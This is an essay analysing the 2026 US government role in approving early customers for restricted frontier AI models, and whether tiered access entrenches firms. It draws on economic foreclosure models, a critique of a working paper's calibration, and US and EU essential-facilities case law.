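OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but at the government's request it instead gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad who need them. The company complied because it considered this the surest way to a wider release within weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that the wider release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The approved customers therefore had a 13-day head start.

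The preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as roughly as good as GPT‑5.5 at half the price. GPT‑5.5 was already on general sale, so holding Terra back probably did little for security, but it gave approved customers two weeks of lower costs.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Critics on the right and left side with the sources. Both the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), respectively, describe the result as licensing in practice. What happened to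 Anthropic in June may also discourage developers from refusing a request.

It is unclear how much of this continued into the autumn. There is no public account of whether officials approved the first customers for GPT‑6 Astra in September. Anthropic did not make the public wait for Fable 5.1 or 5.2, so any review of those models gave no customer a head start in ordinary work. Joint selection continues in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

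### What approval is worth to a customer

The government has not published the names of the approved customers or the criteria for approving them, and Protect Democracy has complained about this. Lutnick's letter mentions "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model reaches people who shouldn't have it. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers for the GPT‑5.6 preview. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. If OpenAI proposed the names and officials only removed risky ones, the preview still went to OpenAI's preferred customers. If officials could add names, lobbying in Washington might have helped a company get access more than having a large account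 with OpenAI.

By themselves, these head starts were too short to entrench any firm. Approved institutions could use Mythos 5 again about five days before Fable 5 returned, and few banks choose a security supplier in five or even thirteen days.

Government approval could do more damage to an excluded firm than one developer's refusal. In the spring, a security firm that Anthropic turned down could still try OpenAI. If the same officials approve both companies' early customers, a firm they distrust may lose both suppliers at once. This came close to happening in the last days of June, when Mythos 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol were available only to selected partners and Fable 5 was available to nobody, though firms without approval could still use GPT‑5.5 and Anthropic's older models.

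Lutnick's letter also let the listed institutions' foreign employees use Mythos 5. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with staff in Canada, had been using Fable 5 but got no such exemption. For a few days, listed institutions could give Mythos 5 to employees in Canada while Legion could not give Fable 5 to anyone. Mayer Brown notes that Legion sued to overturn the June directive. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), by Legion's founder, later supported Protect Democracy's case.

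### Firms outside the United States

Foreign firms had the least access in June. Lutnick's list contained only US institutions, and the Foundation for American Innovation understood that GPT‑5.6 was going only to US companies. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its international Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5. The European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on Mythos access just one day before Trump signed his order.

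Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, and that US officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The US officials apparently had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August whether even an allied government could count as a trusted partner.

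The exclusion was temporary. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide in July, and several European firms are on OpenAI's partner lists. But foreign firms still can't be sure they will keep access. A British security vendor that builds its product on an American model has to tell clients that the US government could cut off the model overnight by sending a letter, while a large American competitor can expect to be among the first to regain access. That disadvantage could last for years, even if the government never sends another letter.

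The same fear could weaken American developers. A foreign buyer that cannot rely on Anthropic or OpenAI has a good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, even if the model is somewhat worse. It is too early to tell how many buyers will do this.

### Developers that have read the rules

Secret rules can also help established developers against newer ones. The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, and on 4 August the White House went through it with selected companies in staff-level meetings. The companies it did not invite learned nothing about the contents, according to Axios. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. They acknowledged that it was not classified, but one told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to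 broadcast them to everyone".

A developer planning a launch needs to know whether its model is likely to count as covered, what evidence officials want about its safeguards, and how many weeks to allow for the review. A developer without this information may finish a model and then spend a month answering questions it could have answered during training. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a month's delay can use up much of the time in which a model can sell at a premium.

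The largest developers also helped shape the process. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the June order, and OpenAI said in June that it was helping to develop the framework. Anthropic has since promised dedicated staff and significant computing power for government testing. If officials come to expect the same from every developer, review will cost small developers far more, relative to their size, than it costs Anthropic.

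Most small developers build nothing near the frontier and will probably never need a review. Developers of open-weight models close to the frontier have the most to lose. They can show a model to trusted partners before publishing it, but they cannot withdraw it afterward the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Officials discussed open-source models at the August meetings. Nvidia, whose chief executive champions these models, had staff at the meetings, but smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent.

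In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act a week before the letter, and by mid-September the government had given it 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged that these records revealed the framework only "very partly".

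The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. There was no sign of a change by early December. Meanwhile, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, had been getting requests to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House can influence the testers, connections there may help a developer as much as good test results.

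A developer that has read the government's unpublished rules has an advantage that fits the definition of entrenchment better than the customers' head starts do. It benefits at every launch until the government publishes the rules, and a rival cannot catch up by building a better product. The size of the advantage is unclear, since nobody has yet publicly identified a developer that launched late because it had not seen the rules.

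### The security case, and a possible check on developers

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. A review gives officials time to test a model, and gives hospitals and power companies time to fix their systems before attackers get the model. Officials may also know things about a customer that Anthropic cannot find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service.

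The security argument is serious, and some critics accept part of it. Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports the fear that foreign military intelligence services could use these models, though it calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Security is a much weaker argument for keeping the procedure secret than for withholding the exact capability threshold. Publishing the threshold might help somebody evade it, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing the deadlines or how to apply to be a trusted partner. Protect Democracy is asking only for unclassified material of this kind.

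Government review could make access fairer. A developer that chooses alone can favour its biggest accounts or its own products, as Anthropic did in August with its scanner, Claude Security. Officials don't have products of their own to favour. In the June order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. These customers bring a developer little money or publicity. Officials who help choose the partners could also insist that competing vendors get a model on the same day.

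There is no public evidence that they have done this. The order's stated aims for choosing partners are secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. None of the agencies it puts in charge of the framework enforces competition law.

Officials can also favour some developers over others. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one developer's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. It notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. AEI, a conservative think tank, objects to government licensing in general because it can come to protect incumbents from competition.

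Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, with the same rules for every frontier developer. Under the current arrangement, a security vendor missing from Lutnick's list in June could not find out whether Anthropic had left it out or an official had removed it.

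## Economic models of a supplier that withholds its best product

A developer that sells both a model and a security scanner may gain by withholding the model from rival scanners. In the late 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other members of the Chicago School, a group of scholars sceptical of antitrust enforcement, argued that a supplier in this position usually gains nothing by excluding rivals. Economists have since identified several conditions under which it does gain.

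### One market, one monopoly profit

Alder and Birch are again two hypothetical firms that look for flaws in banks' software, but now only one developer has a model that can do a thorough scan, and both firms need it. The price of a scan in dollars is 120 minus the number sold each month, so banks buy 60 scans at $60 each or 80 at $40. For simplicity, running the model costs nothing and the two firms have no other costs.

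The most anyone can earn from these banks is $3,600 a month, by selling 60 scans at $60 each. The developer could earn that by buying Alder and cutting off Birch. But it could earn the same amount by supplying both firms and charging each $1,800 for 30 scans. Because there is only one group of final customers, there is only one monopoly profit, and the developer can collect all of it through the price of the model.

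Excluding Birch could even cost the developer money. If banks would pay $10 more for Birch's scans because its reports are clearer, the developer can charge Birch more for the model. On this argument, a developer with a unique model should sell it to every security firm at a high price. If it turns most of them away, it probably has another motive, such as safety.

### Why a monopolist might still exclude

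Alder and Birch have no reason to believe the developer will stop at 60 scans. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) explains this weakness.

Suppose Birch has paid $1,800 for its 30 scans. The developer can then secretly sell Alder 45 scans instead of 30. With 75 scans on the market, the price drops to $45, so Alder's scans bring in $2,025, and the developer can charge Alder that much. Birch's scans bring in only $1,350, so it loses $450. Birch can foresee this, so it refuses to pay $1,800. Once both firms expect secret deals, each buys 40 scans, the price falls to $40, and the developer collects $3,200. With ten security firms instead of two, it would collect only about $1,190.

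Cutting off Birch restores the developer's profit to $3,600, and banks pay $60 a scan instead of $40. The developer is protecting a profit that competition among its own customers would otherwise erode, not extending its monopoly into a new market. Hart and Tirole (1990) first derived this result. In their model, firms can sign any contract, including one with a fixed fee plus a price per unit, so the result doesn't depend on restricting the supplier to simpler pricing.

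An exclusive contract with Alder has the same effect as owning it, so a developer with no security product of its own can also profit from a short customer list. Project Glasswing doesn't fit this theory well, because Anthropic admitted three competing security vendors at the launch, and its published terms at first covered only the vendors' own systems and open-source code. If Anthropic had wanted to protect a partner's profits from competition, it would have picked one vendor and let that vendor sell scans.

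The developer also has less need to exclude anyone if buyers can see what it sells to others or know that it can't sell much more. Rey and Tirole give the example of a visibly tight capacity limit. A developer that is publicly short of chips, as Anthropic was in the spring, cannot sell many more scans.

A law that requires equal terms can backfire in this setting. It stops the developer from offering Alder a secret discount, so the price of a scan goes back up to $60. Rey and Tirole call such laws misguided when the supplier has no competitor, although competition can change the result.

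The evidence for the theory is thin. In one laboratory experiment that Rey and Tirole describe, players in the supplier's role often sold more and earned less when their offers were secret, as the theory predicts. But when the supplier and its customers were separate firms, they shared the profit more evenly than the theory predicts. Field studies were few when Rey and Tirole wrote, and their findings differed. One found that cable operators that owned channels excluded rival channels. Another found that US Steel's huge lease of iron ore in 1906 helped the railroads that bought its steel, though a later critic questioned that conclusion.

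### Raising a rival's costs

A supplier can also hurt a rival without cutting it off. In the 1980s, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit by making its rivals' inputs more expensive or worse, because some of the rivals' customers then switch to it. Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) built a full model of a merger between a supplier and one of its buyers, and found that such a merger could lead to foreclosure.

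The result is surprising because it can hold even when another supplier is just as good. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and one of them buys Alder and stops selling to Birch. Birch now depends entirely on the other developer, which raises its price. Birch's costs go up, and Alder wins some of Birch's clients.

Rey and Tirole point out two conditions. The developer that owns Alder must be able to commit to not supplying Birch, since it would otherwise be tempted to undercut the other developer's high price and win Birch's business. The other developer must also charge by the unit. If it took its profit as a fixed fee, Birch's cost per scan would not rise, so Birch would not raise its prices.

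AI companies do mostly charge by the token. Commitment is harder, but a published safety policy that keeps a model from most customers could provide it, even if the developer adopted the policy purely for safety. Competitors would then expect the developer not to sell to Birch next month.

### A model of AI access

Economist Gaston Besanson applies this reasoning to AI in *The Inference Bottleneck*, the April 2026 working paper that defines τ and κ. In his setup, one developer sells access to its AI model and also has its own product. It sets the access fee and the quality of service, such as speed, reliability and features, on a scale from 0 to 1 for its own product and for each rival's. Rivals then decide whether to enter the market, how much effort to put into their products and what to charge.

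The quality of a finished product is α × service quality + (1 − α) × the firm's own effort. If α is 0.8, the quality of the AI model has four fifths of the weight in the quality of the product.

Besanson uses logit demand, a standard model of how people choose between products. Each product has a value v, its quality minus its price, to which each customer adds a random personal taste. A product's market share is then eᵛ divided by 1 plus the sum of eᵛ for all products, where the 1 stands for buying nothing. If the developer's product and its rival's both have a v of 1, each gets 42% of customers. If the developer then degrades the rival's service until the rival's v falls to 0, the rival's share drops to 21% and the developer's rises to 58%, even though the developer's product has not improved.

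The developer pays for this in lost access fees, because some rivals give up when their service gets worse. Besanson balances the two effects and gets a formula for the gap in service quality:

Δq = (1/γ) × { α × m × sᵤ × [(1 − sᵤ) + s] − pρη / qᵣ }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δq | Service quality of the developer's own product minus that of its rivals |
| γ | How steeply the cost of better service rises |
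| α | Share of a product's quality that comes from the model |
| m | Developer's profit on each sale of its own product |
| sᵤ | Market share of the developer's product |
| s | Market share of each rival |
| p | Fee each rival pays for access |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market |
| η | Percentage rise in that probability when service quality improves by 1% |
| qᵣ | Service quality that rivals receive |

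The part before the minus sign is what the developer gains in its own market by improving its own service and taking customers from degraded rivals. The part after it is the access revenue the developer loses when rivals leave. The developer discriminates if the first part is larger.

The gap widens as the model matters more to the finished product (higher α) and as the developer earns more on its own sales (higher m). It narrows when access fees are higher, when rivals are quicker to leave, or when good service costs more to provide. These results come from changing one parameter at a time while holding market shares and rivals' service quality fixed, although in the full model those would change too. Besanson's text and appendix leave unclear whether more rivals would widen the gap.

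A rival that receives a worse model also puts less effort into its own product, because each improvement wins it fewer customers. Bank customers would then get a scanner that is built on a worse model and is also less well developed.

In one version, a developer attracts rivals, lets them spend money building on its model, and then worsens their service until they are barely better off staying than leaving. If a rival such as Birch could earn $10,000 a month with another model but switching would cost the equivalent of $3,000 a month, the developer can push Birch's profit down to $7,000 a month.

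But shutting rivals out completely may not be a supplier's best strategy. In a companion essay, also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani cite work suggesting that a gatekeeper may prefer rivals to be "living but not thriving", because they keep its platform attractive. They also warn that outsiders would struggle to prove discrimination. A developer's own product may respond faster simply because it runs closer to the model.

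Under Besanson's Proposition 5 on tiered access, the developer's gain from exclusion rises with the tier gap τ whenever some customers lack access, and with partner exclusivity κ whenever there is a tier gap. Besanson treats this problem as separate from slow service and more durable, because competitors can match a developer's speed but cannot make it release a model. The proposition covers only the developer's private gain, and a separate term in the paper accounts for misuse that restriction prevents.

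### The calibration

Besanson applies the model to four companies, using figures as of April 2026, and calls the result a "comparative risk mapping" rather than a set of estimates. Some inputs come from company accounts and user numbers, but others, including α, are Besanson's own judgement.

| Company and market | α | m | Gap reported | τ | κ | Besanson's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
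| Google | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Highest risk of the four |
| OpenAI | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Elevated |
| Microsoft | 0.75 | Not given | None | None | None | High capacity to discriminate, little use of it |
| Anthropic, consumer | 0.70 | Not given | About 0.02 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Anthropic, coding tools | 0.75 | Not given | None; "watch" | 0 | 0 | Elevated; monitor |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | About 1.00 | Not given | None | 0.25–0.40 | 0.95 | Restricted tier that meets the paper's safety conditions |

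Anthropic's consumer business gets a low score because about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and API customers, and Anthropic would lose more by driving them away than it would gain from extra chatbot subscriptions. Coding tools are riskier because Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's API, though Besanson found no public evidence as of April that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Microsoft gets credit for adding Claude to its Copilot products alongside OpenAI's models.

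Besanson also estimates that discrimination causes a total loss of about $66 billion a year, with a range of $35 billion to $95 billion. None of that loss comes from tiered access. Besanson's central estimate of the net effect of tiered access in cybersecurity is zero, with a range from a $5 billion loss to a $5 billion gain.

### Checking the numbers

Besanson writes that readers can reconstruct the gaps by putting the stated values into the formula. For Google this doesn't work.

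With 20 rivals, each rival's share s can be at most (1 − sᵤ) / 20. The product sᵤ × [(1 − sᵤ) + s] is then largest when Google has half the market, and equals 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.025) = 0.2625. Multiplying by α and m gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.2625 = 0.084. Besanson sets γ to 1, so the gap could not exceed 0.084 even if Google lost no access fees. The reported gap is 0.27, more than three times as large.

With Besanson's baseline values, subtracting the lost fees makes the gap negative, which means Google would give its rivals better service than it gives itself. The baseline sets p at 0.15 and ρ and η at 0.5 each, for a product of 0.0375. Solving the model's equation for rivals' service quality gives a qᵣ of about 0.19, so the lost fees are about 0.20 and the gap is −0.11.

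The formula also cannot produce OpenAI's reported gap of 0.20. The paper doesn't state how many rivals OpenAI has, but even with only one, which allows the largest gap, the gain side of the formula cannot exceed 0.19. Subtracting the lost fees makes this gap negative too.

The ranking is also doubtful. OpenAI's α × m is 0.375 and Google's is 0.32, so with the same number of rivals the formula would rank OpenAI above Google. Besanson ranks Google first largely because it owns so many products and its customers find it hard to leave. Those reasons are sensible, but the formula for the gap includes neither factor.

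The main error seems to be in m. Under logit demand, a firm's profit per sale is 1 / (1 − its market share), so m is never below 1, and a company with half the market would have an m of 2. The 0.40 looks like an ordinary accounting margin instead, which is profit as a share of revenue. If Google has half the market and an m of 2, and its other values are unchanged, the gap becomes +0.22. If m follows this formula at every market share, the developer starts to favour its own product once it has about 24% of the market. The mechanism can therefore work, but the figures published for Google and OpenAI do not follow from their inputs.

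### Checking the tiered-access result

Besanson sets κ, the share of customers excluded, at 0.95 for Project Glasswing, based on about 12 partners. He puts the number of Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000, so excluding 95% of them would mean admitting about 15,000. With 12 partners, κ would be 0.99996, and even with the roughly 200 members Glasswing had by June, it would be 0.9993.

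Correcting this barely changes the result, since multiplying τ by 0.95 gives nearly the same answer as multiplying it by 1. A bigger problem is that Besanson defines κ as a share of paying customers but uses it as a share of the developer's rivals in the proof of Proposition 5. Most of Anthropic's customers are not security firms and never wanted Mythos Preview. If 40 vendors compete to sell scanners and 10 have access, the κ that matters for competition is 0.75, whether or not the other 300,000 customers have access.

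The proof also uses τ inconsistently. By definition, a τ of 0.40 means the ordinary model has 60% of the restricted model's capability, so the restricted model is 1.67 times as capable. In the proof, the restricted model is 1.4 times as capable.

The proof's most serious omission is a price for the restricted model. Without one, the developer loses nothing by excluding a customer, and more exclusion is always better. Taken literally, the proof implies that a developer should admit no partners at all. But Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, so turning away a paying customer could reduce its revenue.

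Suppose Birch would spend $500,000 a year on the restricted model and would lose 100 clients without it. Each client that moves to the developer's own scanner brings the developer $20,000 in profit. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the developer gains from excluding Birch only if more than 25 of the 100 clients move to its scanner. If more than 75 go to Alder instead, the developer would have earned more by selling Birch the model.

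When chips are scarce, the developer loses little by refusing Birch, so exclusion is worthwhile even if it captures only a few clients. In that case, Proposition 5 may be roughly right about the direction of the incentive, though its proof doesn't include this reason.

Besanson also assumes that each rival pays a flat fee to enter the market, however much it uses the AI model. Real customers pay by the token, so when a rival given a degraded model loses half its business, the developer loses about half its revenue from that rival. Leaving this out makes discrimination look more profitable than it is. The formula also ignores the customers that each new rival would take from the developer's own product, which makes discrimination look less profitable than it is.

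The paper also assumes a single developer. Besanson acknowledges this, leaves competition between developers to later work, and notes that software for switching between models would weaken the incentive to discriminate. The paper's claim that profits from a restricted tier last as long as the developer chooses depends on this assumption, which became less realistic once OpenAI released GPT‑5.5.

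### When a second supplier has a near-equal model

A second developer now joins the example of Alder, Birch and the banks. It sells its model at cost, but the model is less capable than the first developer's, so each scan takes extra staff time. The table applies Rey and Tirole's equations to this example. "One supplied" means that the first developer auctions exclusive access to its model, and the losing firm uses the second developer's model.

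| Extra cost per scan with the second model | Developer's monthly income, both supplied | Income, one supplied | Price of a scan, both supplied | Price, one supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second model exists | $3,200 | $3,600 | $40 | $60 |
| $30 | $1,950 | $2,100 | $40 | $50 |
| $6 | $462 | $468 | $40 | $42 |
| None; the models are equal | $0 | $0 | $40 | $40 |

With a $30 lead the developer gains $150 a month from exclusivity, and with a $6 lead it gains $6. In this example the gain is the square of the lead divided by six, so halving the lead cuts the gain to a quarter. A near-equal competitor therefore leaves the developer only a small motive to exclude, which almost any other consideration would outweigh.

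The incentive is stronger if the developer owns Alder. With a $30 lead, the two together earn $525 a month more than they would as separate firms, and with a $6 lead they earn $149 more. Even so, the developer would not cut Birch off completely. With the $30 lead, it would sell Birch 20 scans at $30 each, because otherwise Birch would buy them from the second developer and the first would lose the $600. Refusing to sell at any price makes little commercial sense once a rival has a usable substitute.

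In the auction, the developer takes the whole gain from exclusive access. With a $30 lead, Alder and Birch each keep $625 a month if the developer supplies both. If they bid for exclusivity, the winning bid leaves the winner with only $400, the same as the loser.

If the developer instead gives Alder exclusive access for free, Alder earns $2,500 a month and Birch earns $400. Customer incumbents therefore gain most when developers choose partners for reasons other than money and don't charge them for the advantage. The free credits in Project Glasswing come closer to this case than to an auction. If the lead were only $6, free access would be worth much less to Alder, which would earn $1,764 while Birch earned $1,296.

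Buyers who fear exclusion can also switch suppliers before it happens. In the 1990s AT&T sold telephone equipment to regional phone companies that were about to become its competitors. These companies had reason to worry that the equipment arm would favour AT&T, and they could have bought from other manufacturers. Rey and Tirole explain AT&T's 1995 decision to split off the equipment business partly as a way to keep these customers. An AI developer that sells its own security product likewise risks losing security vendors as customers whenever they choose which model to build on.

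### Two suppliers that both sell scanners

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products, which complicates this reassuring conclusion. *Upstream Competition between Vertically Integrated Firms* (Bourreau, Hombert and colleagues, 2010) studies markets such as mobile telephony, where network owners supply smaller companies that compete with them for subscribers. It finds that when two such owners can supply an identical input, its price may stay at the monopoly level without any agreement between them.

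Suppose OpenAI supplies Birch at a high price. OpenAI now earns money whenever Birch makes a sale, so it has less reason to take Birch's clients and can keep the price of its own scanner high. This helps Anthropic, whose scanner then faces less price competition. If Anthropic undercut OpenAI and won Birch's business, it would earn the token revenue, but OpenAI would no longer earn money from Birch's sales and would compete harder on scanners. Anthropic may therefore prefer not to undercut OpenAI.

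This outcome is one possibility, and full price competition is another. In one simple version of the model, the high price can last only if the products are very close substitutes. When a company raises its price, more than 87% of the sales it loses must go to the other two companies, and the rest of the customers buy nothing. The high price is also more likely when the independent firm is inefficient and buys little, because suppliers then gain little by winning its business. The danger is greater if suppliers charge a fixed fee as well as a price per unit, and an outcome with profits above the competitive level then always exists.

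Other studies of integrated suppliers also reach mixed conclusions. Ordover and Shaffer's *Wholesale access in multi-firm markets* finds that competition between such suppliers does not always get a newcomer the input it needs. Hombert, Pouyet and Schutz's *Anticompetitive Vertical Merger Waves* (2013) finds that once every supplier has merged with a buyer, the input's price can stay well above its cost. Such a price is easiest to sustain when the suppliers' market shares are either very unequal or almost equal.

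According to Bourreau and colleagues, an independent supplier with no scanner of its own can break the arrangement, and so can a customer's credible threat to make the input itself. Open-weight models could give a security firm either an independent source or the means to make that threat credible. They may already be good enough for ordinary code scanning. But working out how to exploit a flaw still needed a closed model in June, so Birch had neither option for that work.

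Price competition can also hurt excluded firms in Besanson's formula. In the corrected example, the developer has half the market and the gap is 0.22. A second supplier makes it easier for rivals to leave, so η rises. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the gap to 0.16. But competition also lowers access fees, so the developer loses less when rivals leave. If the fee is also halved, the gap rises to 0.24. This result probably overstates the danger, because the formula assumes that rivals suffer from the developer's poor service when many of them could switch.

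But switching may be harder than one would expect from token prices. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a company that adapts one developer's model for its users and gets better at it over time. Much of what the company learns applies only to that model, so a later competing model has to be good enough to make up for the lost experience. Alder could therefore stay with its first supplier long after an equally good model appears. Lock-in can also hurt a developer that buys the company, because the combined firm commits itself to its own model and may miss a rival model that is cheaper to adapt.

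All these models also assume that a second supplier is willing to sell to Birch. If Birch fails both developers' security vetting, it is in the same position as if the second developer's AI model did not exist.

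## Essential facilities in court, and studies of compelled access

A security firm that both developers have turned away could ask a court to order one of them to sell to it. The firm would probably lose in the United States. It would have a somewhat better chance under European law, but it would first have to prove that the developer dominates a market.

American law generally lets a business choose its customers. The Sherman Act of 1890 limits that freedom. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a violation takes at least two parties. Section 2 bans monopolising a market, which one company can do alone. Under the essential facilities doctrine, a monopolist may have to share an input that its rivals need and cannot practically duplicate.

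### When American courts ordered sharing

The essential facilities doctrine began with *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of competing railroads jointly owned the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains used to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court told them to admit other railroads on reasonable terms or break up their association.

In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Court applied a similar duty to a single company. Otter Tail supplied electricity to several hundred towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns tried to set up their own utilities, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. The Court found that Otter Tail had used its control of transmission to keep the towns as customers.

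A federal appeals court set out the usual test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. Under the test, a plaintiff must show that:

1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor its use; and
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

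*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) rested on different grounds. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales without a good business reason.

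The Court has since become much more sceptical. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. A customer of AT&T had complained that Verizon was slow to give rival phone companies the network connections that a 1996 law required. The Court noted that Verizon had never sold this access voluntarily. It also warned that forced sharing can discourage investment by both sides, require judges to set prices and make collusion easier. It said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it.

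Lower courts have read *Aspen* narrowly since. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court required a plaintiff to show that the monopolist had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and that its conduct made sense only as a way to exclude rivals.

### A restricted model under the American tests

Even the first part of the MCI test is difficult to meet. If a court accepted a narrow market for models that can find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic may have had it to itself when it announced Mythos Preview, but only until OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 later in April. American courts look for lasting market power, and they rarely find a monopoly where a company has less than half the market.

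The second part depends on who would have to duplicate the facility. A small scanner company cannot train a frontier model, but it doesn't need to if it can buy a similar one, and courts consider such alternatives. Open-weight models can replace frontier models more easily in code scanning than in developing attacks, so a firm that stages attacks has a better argument than one that only looks for bugs.

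A firm that fails both developers' vetting cannot get an equal model from anyone. This is a gap in the law, because neither developer is a monopolist and American courts have generally refused to treat two independent companies as one.

A plaintiff could show denial more easily, provided it competes with the developer. A scanner company meets that condition because it competes with Anthropic's Claude Security, but a water utility does not. The claim was stronger in May than it is now, because any qualified security firm has been able to apply for Mythos since October.

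To show that access is feasible, the plaintiff could point out that Anthropic already serves the same model to others through the same interface. Anthropic could answer that every additional customer used scarce chips in the spring, that checking applicants takes time, and that an unsuitable customer could cause serious harm. From July, a developer could add that the government reportedly had to approve its partners, so the refusal was not entirely its own decision.

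The Aspen argument is no easier to make. Anthropic had dealt with many of the excluded firms before, selling them earlier models, but it had never sold them Mythos Preview. It turned down customers who would have paid, but if its chips were fully used, it gave up little or no profit. A court could also attribute the refusal to Anthropic's safety reasons.

OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor looks more like Aspen than Glasswing does, because Cursor was an existing, paying customer. But other developers sell coding models, so Cursor would probably struggle to prove monopoly power too.

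### European law and the Android Auto judgment

Under EU law, a dominant company must not abuse its position. A market share above 50% normally creates a presumption of dominance.

In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a much larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rival's refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, the service was indispensable, and there was no objective justification. The service was not indispensable because the publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks instead. The publisher would also have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with about as many readers as its rival, not just that a small newspaper could not afford one.

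That test is whether a company of similar size could build a second model. OpenAI did so with GPT‑5.5, so a claim against Anthropic would probably fail.

In *Microsoft v. Commission* (2007), the EU's lower court applied the law more strictly to a dominant company. Microsoft had withheld technical information that rival server software needed to work properly with Windows, and the court upheld the Commission's finding of abuse. A risk that the refusal would eliminate effective competition was enough, even if a few rivals survived in small niches. Because Microsoft claimed intellectual property rights, the Commission also had to show harm to new products, and the court accepted that holding back technical development could count as such harm.

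An excluded scanner company could make a similar argument if it had planned a product that the selected vendors did not offer. But rival servers had to work with Windows because Windows ran on nearly all office computers. A scanner can run on any sufficiently capable model, so the case that any one model is indispensable is much weaker.

The Android Auto judgment, *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), gives excluded firms their best argument. The energy company Enel X had made an app for finding and booking electric-car charging stations. In 2018 Google refused to make the app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how the law applied.

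The Court said that the Bronner requirement of indispensability does not apply when a dominant company built a platform intending to let other businesses use it. In that situation, access need only make the other company's product more attractive to consumers. Enel X could therefore have a case even though drivers could still use its app on their phones.

A frontier model sold through an API looks like such a platform, because the developer built it for others to build on. Anthropic could reply that it designed the restricted Mythos service only for a small group of defenders, but that became harder to argue once the company opened Mythos to applicants and started preparing to put it into partners' products.

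The Court also accepted that a dominant company can refuse access if giving it to the particular app would compromise the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or if access is technically impossible. If the only problem is that the company hasn't yet built the necessary software template, it must build one within a reasonable time and may charge a suitable fee.

This would make it hard for a developer to defend refusing every security company it had not selected. The developer would have to explain what makes a particular applicant's product dangerous. If Anthropic were dominant, it could justify giving its own scanner earlier access to Mythos 5 for as long as it needed to check other vendors' products, but not indefinitely.

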